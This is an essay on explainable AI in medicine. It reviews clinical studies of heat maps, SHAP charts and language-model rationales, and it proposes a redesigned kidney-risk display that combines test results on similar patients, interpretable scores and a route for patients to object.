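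The trial has since appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health*. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) reports the trial's main figure, an odds ratio of 1.84 for a correct diagnosis. For a doctor who reads 80% of scans correctly without help, that would mean reading about 88% correctly. But the figure compares correct, annotated AI advice with no AI, so it includes the benefit of the prediction itself and leaves out the scans on which the AI was wrong.

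Gaube and colleagues concluded that dismissing correct advice did more harm than following wrong advice. This may be partly because the AI was right on 80% of the scans, which gave doctors more chances to make the first mistake than the second. Suppose a doctor overrules 10% of the 40 correct predictions and follows 30% of the ten incorrect ones. The doctor then makes four errors by relying too little on the AI and three by relying too much, despite being three times as likely to mishandle an incorrect prediction. With a less accurate model, following wrong advice could easily do more harm than dismissing correct advice.

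An annotation on a brain scan also directs a radiologist to a place where there may be blood, which the radiologist can then check. The insulin bar in the kidney chart directs a doctor to an entry in the record, which doesn't show whether the kidneys are diseased. So the trial supports explanations that point to evidence of the disease itself more than it supports feature attributions in general.

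Doctors often ignore good advice even when it comes with an explanation. Ud Din and colleagues describe a trial in a working emergency department, where 45 physicians received an accurate model's predictions with heat maps but did not change their diagnoses. In *Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals, Yet the Human-AI Team Still Falls Short* (2024), optometrists decided how urgently to refer patients in 20 written cases. Explanations helped, but the optometrists still did worse than the AI alone. They always judged the cases without AI first, so practice may explain part of their improvement.

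The format of a model's advice also affects clinicians' decisions. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* describes an experiment by Spitzer and colleagues in which radiologists received advice from a language model. They did best when the advice included step-by-step reasoning. A list of possible diagnoses, though more familiar to doctors, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions. A radiologist can at least check step-by-step reasoning about a scan as an argument, even if it misdescribes how the model reached its answer.

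### When the model is wrong

Xu and colleagues ran a second experiment, in which 623 people with no medical training tried to tell melanomas from harmless moles. The AI was right on ten of each person's 12 images. Written explanations made people follow the AI more, both when it was right and when it was wrong. When it was right, a prediction alone raised accuracy by 8.6 points, and a prediction with a written explanation raised it by 13.4. When it was wrong, a prediction alone lowered accuracy by 14.6 points, and a prediction with a written explanation lowered it by 21.1.

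The overall effect depends on how often the AI is right:

$$\text{net change}=a\,g-(1-a)\,l$$

Here $a$ is the proportion of correct predictions, $g$ is the gain in accuracy when the prediction is correct, and $l$ is the loss when it is wrong. With ten correct predictions out of 12, the net gain is about 7.7 points for written explanations and 4.7 for bare predictions. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate model, written explanations would have the larger net gain until the model's accuracy fell to about 58%.

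The written explanations did well by this measure, but the average weights all errors equally. Mistaking a melanoma for a harmless mole could be fatal, while the opposite error may only lead to a doctor's visit. Most of the improvement people got from AI in this experiment came from recognizing harmless moles.

GPT-4V wrote an explanation for whatever prediction the researchers gave it. In one case, the model had misclassified an unusual but harmless mole as a melanoma, and GPT-4V produced a plausible account of the mole's asymmetry, color and border. Lim and colleagues described a similar danger when they compared an AI that justifies every decision to a hired rhetorician.

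Wrong predictions barely affected the accuracy of the 153 physicians, whichever display they saw. Xu suggests in Zewe's article that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training. That is plausible, and medical students, who know less about skin disease, deferred to the AI more often. But the physicians had named the right disease first in only 11.5% of cases without AI, so wrong predictions could not have lowered their accuracy much. The physicians also had only a photograph, with no medical history and no chance to examine the patient.

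Expertise did not fully protect physicians from depending on the AI. Xu and colleagues counted how many participants were right *only* when the AI was right. Among physicians with written explanations, this group was 19 points larger when the AI's answer came first than when they had to answer first. The order made no clear difference to final accuracy, but asking for the physician's own diagnosis first still seems a sensible precaution, and it takes little effort.

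Few other studies have examined wrong advice closely. Only six of the 51 in Ud Din and colleagues' review explicitly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from it:

- Two found that explanations helped. Both used displays designed to prevent uncritical acceptance. One deliberately slowed the clinician down, and the other presented contrasting explanations.
- Two found harm. In one, clinicians went along with 86% of deliberately wrong predictions. In the other, which involved 28 clinicians and breast cancer, more detailed explanations made diagnoses less accurate.
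- One found no effect, and one had mixed results, because explanations increased confidence in correct and incorrect predictions alike.

Six studies with such different designs cannot settle the question, but they give hospitals little reason to assume that an ordinary heat map or bar chart will help staff catch a model's mistakes.

Doctors can follow an AI's mistakes even when it gives no explanation. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, recruited 223 people online who said that they worked as doctors. They treated imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had labeled each patient as highly or only slightly sensitive to a drug, but the labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, with 105 participants, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. Participants saw the outcome for each of 60 patients immediately after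 deciding whether to treat.

Participants gave the drug to 89% of the patients with the "high" label and 56% of those with the "low" label. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the "high" group and 51 for the "low" group, when the correct answer for both was 50. In the second experiment, with 118 participants, the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Participants still rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the "high" group and 47.2 for the "low" group, when the correct answer was zero.

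Following the labels made them harder to disprove. In the first experiment, the average participant left only about three of the 30 "high" patients untreated, too few to show how such patients do without the drug. Lack of evidence is a weaker excuse in the second experiment, where participants left about 19 of the 30 "low" patients untreated and could see that most of them recovered.

The task was artificial, since participants knew nothing about a patient except the label and had no reason at first to doubt it. Vinas and colleagues also took participants' word that they were doctors. The experiments show how strong a tendency an explanation might have to overcome, but not whether one would have helped, because no participant saw an explanation.

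### Trust, satisfaction and understanding

Explanations look much better when researchers ask clinicians what they think of them. Ud Din and colleagues counted the results separately for each outcome that researchers had measured explicitly:

| Outcome | Studies | Positive results |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians find the explanation useful | 22 | 20 |
| Clinicians understand it | 33 | 25 |
| Clinicians trust the AI or feel more confident | 33 | 24 |
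| Diagnoses or decisions improve | 34 | 23 |
| Clinicians resist wrong advice | 6 | 2 |

The fourth row is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of those studies compared AI plus an explanation against no AI. Ud Din and colleagues count the study of 35 neurosurgeons as a positive result, although nearly all of the neurosurgeons' improvement came from the prediction. The studies are also small, with a median of ten clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues rated about 60% of them at high risk of bias.

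In the study where clinicians accepted 86% of the wrong predictions, they chose SHAP as their preferred explanation in 58% of cases. People can like an explanation that doesn't protect them from errors. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports that an AI with explanations raised dermatologists' confidence and trust in the system more than an AI without explanations did. But Xu and colleagues note that the experiment found no significant difference in diagnostic accuracy.

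Software can produce a SHAP chart for a bad model as easily as for a good one, so explanations can increase trust in unreliable models too. Health professionals may care more about testing than about explanations. The 41 surveyed by Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez in *Towards HCXAI* ranked clinical validation above explainability as a reason for trust.

Clinicians' own reports of understanding can be unreliable. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which 27 ophthalmologists saw six kinds of AI output and often overestimated how well they understood it. Babic and colleagues feared this when they wrote of "ersatz understanding". The study doesn't show that the ophthalmologists would have made better decisions without the explanations, but it does mean that asking clinicians whether an explanation was clear is a poor test of whether it worked.

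Between 2022 and 2024, researchers interviewed 13 clinicians in Austria, Italy and Germany about a tool being developed to detect early cachexia, a dangerous wasting of the body, from scans of people with lung cancer. Seven called an explanation essential, and four called it nice to have. One wanted to be able to check whether an error in the patient's recorded weight had caused an alert.

The researchers also showed them a SHAP display for an imaginary patient. Only a minority said they could make meaningful use of the features, and all of them were specialists in nuclear medicine, not the doctors who would be treating the patient. The sample was small and nobody had to make a decision, but the interviews suggest a limit to Cinà and colleagues' argument that doctors know what the entries in a health record mean. That knowledge won't help if the features are scan measurements that only another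 specialist can interpret.

Most of these experiments used images, so they are indirect evidence about the kidney chart, whose four features any doctor would understand. Research on reliance is also limited more generally. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reports that most of the studies it reviewed used novices and about a third simulated the AI. Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues excluded simulated systems from *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) and still found 82 user studies. They note that most evaluations of explanations concentrate on understanding, trust and performance. Any of these could improve while users fail to catch errors. Xu's untrained participants, for example, performed better on average but followed wrong advice more often.

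### Better decisions and better reasons

People can be right for bad reasons, so better decisions would not prove that an explanation had justified them. Three dermatologists rated the quality of the explanations that Xu and colleagues used. When the AI was right, GPT-4V's explanations helped untrained people reach more correct diagnoses, even if the dermatologists had rated those explanations as poor. Much of what the participants read did not support the diagnosis well.

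In the *JAMA* experiment, by contrast, a heat map that highlighted low bone density gave clinicians a good reason to doubt a prediction of pneumonia, yet their accuracy hardly recovered. The reason was still good even though they failed to use it, and a colleague who reviewed the case later could have pointed to the heat map and objected.

Information about past performance can improve decisions without explaining the model. Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence Scores*, compared five ways of telling 272 participants how well an AI performed. Participants made better decisions when told how the AI had performed on similar past cases, especially when it was confident but wrong, though they did not report understanding it any better. Stating its overall accuracy, the usual practice, did not improve their decisions. The abstract doesn't identify the participants as clinicians,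 so the result may not hold for doctors.

In the kidney case, the screen might show that one of ten earlier patients who had the same score and had taken insulin only because of steroid treatment had kidney disease. That would be a good reason to doubt the 60% for another such patient, although it wouldn't show how the model calculated the score. The hospital would first have to know that steroid patients were a relevant group, and ten cases are too few for a precise estimate.

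Experiments on accuracy are therefore more relevant to the hospital's choice of display than to the doctor's decision about a patient. If clinicians diagnose more accurately with annotated scans, the hospital has a good reason to provide them. But a doctor who postpones a patient's scan still needs reasons that concern that patient. A chart could also be useful without changing average accuracy. It might help one patient in a thousand discover that the insulin prescription belonged to someone else, and none of these experiments measured that.

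Researchers could test justification more directly by showing the bar chart to only some doctors and asking all of them to write down why they would postpone the scan. Kidney specialists could then grade the reasons without knowing which doctors saw the chart or what happened to the patients. Comparing the two groups' grades and the accuracy of their decisions would show whether the chart improved the reasons, the decisions, both or neither.

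## What could support a clinical decision instead

### What clinicians and patients ask for

Clinicians say they want feature lists, among other things. *What Clinicians Want* (Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with ten clinicians at a Toronto children's hospital, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. The researchers described hypothetical alerts, such as a warning of cardiac arrest in a patient who had seemed safe. The clinicians mainly saw explanations as a way to justify their own decisions to patients and colleagues. They wanted to know which features had driven a prediction, how certain it was and what the model didn't know about the patient. They could accept a less accurate model if it was clear why it fell short.

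This is awkward for the critique, because these clinicians wanted feature lists for the purpose that critics say the lists cannot serve. But the ten clinicians may have been wrong about what would help them, and they were discussing tools they had not yet used.

In more recent interviews, clinicians put more weight on background information. For *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026) spoke to eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know where the training data came from and which patients the developers had left out, so that they could judge whether the model suited their patient. They also wanted more than the usual performance measure, the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model scores a sick patient above a healthy one. The AUC would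 stay the same if the kidney model halved all its percentages, so a doctor can't use it to work out what 60% means.

The clinicians also asked for specific warnings. Mingels and colleagues mention a tool that estimates the risk of recurrence for people who have already completed treatment for breast cancer. When researchers applied it to the choice of a first treatment, its recommendations were inadequate, though a chart of its features could have looked sensible.

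In *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the same interviews in November. They found that clinicians cared most about how to act on an output, while the AI experts concentrated on technical characteristics and performance. Clinicians also reported little legal or organizational support for dealing with errors and uncertainty. A doctor who doubts the 60% needs somewhere to raise that doubt, and no explanation can provide that. Only eight of the 26 invited clinicians took part, so the interviews don't show how common these views are.

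Clinicians may not want an explanation every time. One HIV clinician in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* would open an explanation only if the prediction contradicted their own impression. A senior neonatal doctor in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* preferred one explanation to another because it "fits with my ground truth", but an explanation that fits what a doctor already believes is unlikely to correct a mistake.

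The defenders' best recent evidence on preferences comes from Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*. They showed 39 nurses and physicians three kinds of explanation for a model that predicts death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours: a feature attribution, a counterfactual (a small set of changes to the record that would bring the score below a threshold), and a rule listing conditions sufficient for the prediction. Attributions increased trust and understanding the most, and did the most to change which features participants thought important. Nearly half of participants wanted to see several types together.

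These results provide little evidence about whether attributions improve decisions. All five cases were high-risk by design, so participants had no chance to reject a false alarm. Brown and colleagues measured influence by asking participants for the five most important features, but the attribution display showed the top five, which nearly gave participants the answer.

One of their counterfactuals also repeats the insulin problem. It lowered the score by changing four entries, including how much oxygen the patient was receiving. Staff presumably give more oxygen to sicker patients, so the entry predicts deterioration, but turning the oxygen down could kill a patient.

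Patients may be especially prone to this mistake. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that physicians and people standing in for patients both valued causal and mechanistic explanations, but patients were more satisfied with counterfactual ones.

The University of Michigan's *Patients willing to accept AI as long as doctor is nearby* describes a survey that points to other priorities. US adults were more likely to choose medical AI that performed better, used representative data, had official approval, and was used with a clinician present.

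### Test results for similar patients

According to the Validation View, good test results are enough to justify using a model. Clinicians are asking more narrowly how well the model performed on patients like the one they are treating.

In the invented example from earlier, 60 of 100 patients with a score of 60% had kidney disease. With so few patients, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 69%. Ten of the 100 had received insulin only because of steroid treatment, and one of those ten had the disease. The plausible range for that group is about 2% to 40%, so ten patients are too few to tell the doctor what the risk is. They are enough to show that 60% is probably too high. If the true risk were 60%, the chance of finding at most one case among ten patients would be

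$$0.4^{10}+10\times 0.6\times 0.4^{9}\approx 0.0017$$

or less than one in 500.

Results from a narrower group are more relevant to the patient but are based on fewer people. A hospital that searched hundreds of small groups would also find some that looked unusual by chance, so it should check any such group again on new patients before adding a warning to the screen.

This work has to continue after the model is in use, because a hospital can list only the failures that somebody has found. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, argues that a drug's effect in a trial often carries over to other hospitals, but that a model may fail even at another hospital in the same city, because staff there use different cameras or label data differently. A model can also get good test results by a bad method. Grote cites a study by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, which found that many accurate models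 for detecting COVID-19 from chest X-rays relied on text markers, the edges of the image or the position of the patient's shoulders.

### Models that people can read

Rudin proposes replacing the black box with a model that people can follow. The two-feature kidney model is already simple enough, and a hospital could print all of it on a card: 10% risk with neither feature, 20% with hypertension alone, 30% with insulin alone and 60% with both. A patient whose insulin entry was wrong could look up the corrected risk without using explanation software or choosing a comparison group.

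Rudin denies that black boxes are necessarily more accurate, and thinks developers can narrow any gap by using better data and choosing variables more carefully. The pneumonia project supports this for ordinary medical records, since its readable model slightly outperformed the alternatives. The argument is harder to make for medical images. Grote prefers interpretable models overall, but doubts that a regression or a decision tree could replace a deep-learning system that reads scans very well.

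Grote distinguishes strong interpretability, which requires a simple model, from moderate interpretability, which comes from building readable parts into a deep-learning model. Barnett and colleagues built a moderately interpretable model for mammograms. Radiologists marked the edges of lesions in a set of images. The model learned typical patterns from these marks, and training penalized it for using irrelevant parts of the image. When it assesses a new lesion, it shows which typical pattern the lesion resembles. A radiologist can disagree with that comparison on medical grounds, which is much harder with a heat map that shows only where to look.

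The radiologists in the study ranked a malignant lesion above a benign one about 91% of the time, compared with about 84% for the model. Grote points out that it is unclear how an unconstrained model would have done, so we can't tell how much accuracy, if any, was lost by making the model readable. Grote is also unsure where to draw the line between a built-in explanation and one added to a finished model. The method may not suit diseases whose signs doctors understand poorly.

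Readable models can also give people too much information to take in. Grote cites research in which this made it hard for people to spot errors, even in quite simple models.

When accuracy and readability conflict, Grote would choose a model whose behavior is stable and well understood over one that performs very well in some conditions and very badly in others. This is sensible if the loss of accuracy is small or the black box is fragile. Otherwise London's objection applies. If a stable, well-tested black box finds 90 of every 100 cancers and the readable model finds 85, being able to read the model is a poor reason for missing five more cancers, unless reading it prevents at least as much harm.

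### Estimating what a treatment would do

A doctor deciding about the scan needs to know how the patient would fare with the contrast dye and without it. A causal model can estimate this, but the data can't settle the matter alone. Suppose that a hospital has records of 1,000 patients, and that its doctors usually avoid giving the dye to people with diseased kidneys:

| Kidneys | Injured after receiving the dye | Injured without the dye |
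|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 14 of 700 (2%) | 2 of 100 (2%) |
| Diseased | 4 of 20 (20%) | 18 of 180 (10%) |
| All patients | 18 of 720 (2.5%) | 20 of 280 (7.1%) |

A model trained on whether patients had received the dye, without information about their kidneys, would learn that the dye goes with *fewer* injuries. In these invented data, it actually doubles the risk for patients with diseased kidneys. To estimate its effect, an analyst compares patients whose kidneys are in the same state, and then weights the results by how likely each state is:

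$$P(\text{injury}\mid do(\text{dye}))=\sum_{k}P(\text{injury}\mid \text{dye},k)\,P(k)$$

Here $k$ is the state of the kidneys. For a patient with a 60% chance of kidney disease, the risk of injury with the dye is 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 2%, or 12.8%. Without the dye it is 6.8%. The doctor can tell the patient that the dye would add about six percentage points to the risk. If the chance of kidney disease were 10%, the dye would add one point. These figures inform the decision more directly than any division of the 60% among features could.

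They also depend on assumptions. The records must include everything that affected both the doctors' choices and the patients' risk. If doctors gave the dye only to the most robust patients with diseased kidneys, the 20% would be too low. Enough similar patients must also have received each option. Only 20 patients with diseased kidneys received the dye, so their true risk could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 44%. Finally, patients given the dye must have received much the same product and dose. A randomized trial would remove the need for the first assumption, but it costs more and may be unethical if doctors already have good reason to expect harm.

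Das and Tan (2026), in *From Signals to Causes*, propose a more ambitious version for models that use scans and other measurements. They describe the process with three equations:

$$D=f_D(R,U_D),\qquad X=f_X(D,A,U_X),\qquad Y=f_Y(D,U_Y)$$

Risk factors $R$, such as smoking, affect the disease $D$. The disease and the equipment $A$ affect the scan $X$, and the disease affects the outcome $Y$. Each $U$ stands for other, independent influences. With a model of this form, researchers could ask how a patient's risk would differ if the patient had never smoked, and the answer should not depend on which scanner the hospital owns.

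The proposal is conceptual and includes no experiment. Its third equation leaves out treatment, so it would not fit the pneumonia case, where intensive care helped people with asthma survive. A hospital that used these equations to decide whom to admit would repeat the original mistake unless it also accounted for the care patients received.

### Features that are enough to fix the output

Sonna and Grastien (2026), in *Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning*, keep the black box but want *abductive explanations* of its decisions. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of a patient's features that guarantees the model's decision, so anyone who shares those features will get the same decision, whatever else is in their record.

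Suppose the hospital flags patients whose risk is at least 50%. For the patient with both features, the abductive explanation is insulin *and* hypertension, because changing either entry brings the risk below 50%. If the hospital instead flags patients at 25% or more, insulin alone is enough, because the risk is 30% even without hypertension. A patient contesting the flag then knows that disputing the blood pressure reading won't remove it, a guarantee that LIME and SHAP don't provide.

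To find an abductive explanation, software can start with the full record and try dropping one feature at a time. If changing the dropped features could alter the decision, the software puts the last one back. This is easy with four yes-or-no features, which allow only 16 records. With 50, there are more than a quadrillion, so the software has to work from the model's internal structure, which a vendor may keep secret. The search may also include patients who could not exist, though Sonna and Grastien suggest using background knowledge to exclude them. The rules that Brown and colleagues showed to clinicians came from a method called Anchors, which offers a weaker guarantee, that other changes are unlikely to alter the prediction.

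Sonna and Grastien also use their explanations to audit models. Doctors treat some findings as sufficient to diagnose a disease. When a patient has such a finding, they call the model's diagnosis *aligned* only if it is positive and every abductive explanation of it includes the finding. If insulin and hypertension were enough for the model to reach the diagnosis without the finding, the model would fail the audit even though its diagnosis was correct.

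This could reveal a model that reaches correct diagnoses while ignoring decisive evidence. But the rule is too strict when a patient has two findings and either one is enough to make the diagnosis. A model that accepted either finding alone would fail the audit, even though a doctor would do the same.

The guarantee covers only the model's decision. The doctor can be certain that insulin triggers the flag at 25%, but learns nothing more about the patient's kidneys from this.

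### A test, a trial or a guideline

The best support for acting on a prediction is often evidence that the model didn't produce. If an abnormal kidney test is five times as common in people with kidney disease as in those without it, an abnormal result raises this patient's risk from 60% to about 88%. The doctor can then defend the decision mostly by pointing to the test. Testing takes time and money, and it helps only with conditions that a test can detect now.

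A trial or guideline can connect the result to an action. The link has to be specific, because a doctor could not determine from a general reference to "kidney guidelines" whether this patient should have the dye. Many guidelines also base their limits on measured kidney function, so a 60% score from software might not meet their conditions.

*Governing Clinical AI Deployment* shows that a vague link to clinical guidelines can contribute little to a decision. Its formula for deciding when AI may act includes a component for guidelines, but that component barely varied between patients, and removing it left decisions unchanged in 15 of 18 combinations of scenario and model. The paper acknowledges that the component is not yet a valid measure of whether a decision follows guidelines.

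### Written rationales from language models

A language model could write an explanation much closer to a doctor's reasoning: "This patient takes insulin, which suggests long-standing diabetes, a common cause of kidney disease. Check kidney function before giving contrast dye." Unlike a bar chart, this is an argument about the patient, so step 3 doesn't rule it out. But the argument has to be correct, and for some purposes it also matters whether it reflects how the model reached its answer.

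An AI's diagnosis can easily be wrong. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues in Lahore, Pakistan. In one written case, a woman had drooping eyelids, weakness that worsened during the day, and antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis. The AI suggested ALS instead and supported it with an electrical test of the muscles that was not in the case.

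The researchers had planted this error. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers. Those with access to accurate advice on all six cases averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those with access to advice that contained errors in three cases averaged 73.3%. If the errors affected only those three cases, they lowered scores on them by about 23 points on average. The trial can't show how well the physicians would have done without AI, or how much the course helped.

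Physicians can also find AI explanations inadequate. In *Governing Clinical AI Deployment*, three physicians rated explanations of 50 cases on scales with a midpoint of 3. On average, they rated overall clinical usefulness 2.07 and links to evidence 2.47. Only conciseness scored above the midpoint.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) found more favorable results. Step-by-step reasoning helped the radiologists in their study even though the researchers left GPT-4's errors and invented details in its advice, as *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* explains.

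How convincing a rationale seems is a poor guide to its quality. Zewe reports that the untrained participants in the skin study found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians, who preferred a written report combined with a box around the relevant part of the image. Half the participants trusted false AI diagnoses. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, 22 clinicians used a conversational AI to diagnose lung disease. The format of its explanations affected their trust and mental effort but had no detectable effect on their accuracy.

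Even a medically correct rationale may not reflect what produced the answer. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) distinguishes a faithful explanation, which cites facts that really support the model's current answer, from a valid counterfactual, which identifies a realistic change to the case that would make a different answer more appropriate. The study tests whether models can produce valid counterfactuals and whether their answers hold up when a demographic description comes before the case. It does not score how faithful the explanations are, so it leaves open whether clinical language models' explanations reflect the real basis of their answers.

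Suppose mentioning a patient's race changes the model's recommendation, but the written rationale cites only blood tests. If the blood tests justify the treatment, the doctor still has a good reason to give it. But the rationale is misleading to a patient who suspects discrimination. To investigate, the hospital would have to rerun the case with the mention of race changed, rather than simply ask the model whether race mattered.

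A rationale is safest used as a draft. Each factual claim should link to an entry in the record, and the doctor should check the reasoning before adopting it. In the Lahore case, software that searched the record for the muscle test would not have found it. The editorial *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* similarly recommends testing whether sources support what these systems write and whether their answers are consistent.

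### The candidates compared

No experiment has compared all of these options, so the ratings below rest on the arguments and evidence above.

| Candidate | Justifiability | Contestability | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Can prompt a useful check | Helps find wrong entries | Helps auditors |
| Test results for similar patients | Strong support for believing the risk | Strong if the patient's group has poor results | Strong if someone independent checks them |
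| Interpretable model | Shows how the score arose, but not what causes the disease | Strong, because anyone can recompute the score | Strong for a rule that ranks patients |
| Estimate of a treatment's effect | Strongest for choosing a treatment, if its assumptions hold | People can dispute the stated assumptions | Depends on who reviews the assumptions |
| Abductive explanation | Weak, because it concerns only the output | Shows which entries could not have mattered | Helps auditors |
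| Confirming test, trial or guideline | Strong when it applies to this patient | Strong, because a new result can overturn the decision | A guideline ties the decision to a public standard |
| Language-model rationale | Good once a doctor has checked it | Gives people claims to dispute, but may hide the real basis | Weak |

The choice of display matters least to a clinical decision's legitimacy. A published rule, an independent audit and an appeal process must all exist before a display can include references to them.

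### The kidney display, rewritten

A better display would combine several of these candidates. The version below is for a patient whose last kidney test was more than a year ago, and it uses the two-feature model and the invented test results.

| Text on the screen | What it mainly serves |
|---|---|
| Estimated chance of kidney disease now: 60%. Of 100 earlier patients here with this score, 60 had it (plausible range 50–69%). | Justifiability |
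| Why was insulin prescribed? Only because of steroid treatment: about 10%, based on ten patients. Any other reason: 66%. | Justifiability and contestability |
| Not used in this estimate: kidney tests. Last result on file: 14 months ago. | Justifiability and contestability |
| Next step: kidney blood test before contrast dye (opens the hospital's guideline). | Justifiability |
| Entries used: insulin prescription, 3 March; high blood pressure, one reading, 3 March. Score without the first: 20%. Score without the second: 30%. These figures do not show the effect of treatment. | Contestability |
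| Doctor's decision and reasons: (the doctor fills this in). | Justifiability |
| To object: the name of a senior doctor who can change the decision, and a date for the reply. | Contestability |
| For adult hospital patients only. Who approved it, when auditors last checked it, and its results for different groups of patients. | Legitimacy |

The doctor could now say, "You take insulin for diabetes, which can damage the kidneys, and you haven't had a kidney test for over a year. I want to do one before you have the dye." These reasons are all about the patient, and a colleague could check them. The 60% supports the decision to test, but the doctor doesn't have to defend how the software calculated it.

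The patient could object in several ways. If the insulin was only for a reaction to steroids, the second row shows that the estimate falls to about 10%. If another hospital found normal kidney function last month, the third row shows that the model didn't have that result. The patient might also point out that the blood pressure entry comes from a single reading taken when they were nervous. The doctor can check each objection, and the patient knows who can reverse the decision.

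The entry for the doctor's own reasons keeps the estimate separate from the recommendation. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends explaining this distinction to patients, along with how certain the result is and whether it changes their options. The last row would normally link to the hospital's explanation of how it chose and monitors the model.

Eight rows are too many to read on a busy ward. The Dutch clinicians wanted information in layers, so the screen could open with the first four rows and show the rest on request. The objection details should also go to the patient on paper, since patients rarely see the doctor's screen.

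The display would be expensive to maintain because someone would have to keep its test results current and answer the objections. It is also untested. The experiment with 272 participants supports showing a model's record on similar cases, but doctors might still read only the 60%.

### What is left for feature attributions

The rewritten display has no SHAP chart. A doctor can easily do without one when a model has two features, but the model that Brown and colleagues explained had 55, recorded at many points in time. Nobody could check every entry for every patient, so a defender of attributions can fairly ask how the doctor should know where to start.

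One option is to rerun the model with each entry removed in turn and list the entries that change the score most. This avoids the misleading zero that SHAP gave hypertension when the comparison patient had it too. But it fails when two entries carry the same information. Suppose a model gives a 60% risk if the record contains an insulin prescription, a diabetes diagnosis or both, and 20% if it contains neither. If both entries were put in this record by mistake and belong to another patient, removing either one alone leaves the score at 60%, so neither looks important. When the comparison patient has neither entry, SHAP gives each one 20 points, so the doctor can find both mistakes.

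Attributions can help find input errors, though no single method finds them all. A hospital could keep the attribution chart behind a button labeled "entries to check first", with the comparison group stated below it. This label describes the chart's use much more accurately than "contributors" or "reasons".

Attributions are also useful before a model reaches patients. Grote thinks heat maps can expose obvious shortcuts, such as the text markers on COVID-19 X-rays, and that grouping the maps from many images could reveal a little about how the whole model works. Auditors can combine heat maps with direct experiments. Tomašev and colleagues, whose model predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, set the weights of individual variables to zero to see how the predictions changed. Unlike a doctor with a patient waiting, auditors have time to find out why a strange feature affects the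 predictions, and they can retest the model after its developers remove that feature.
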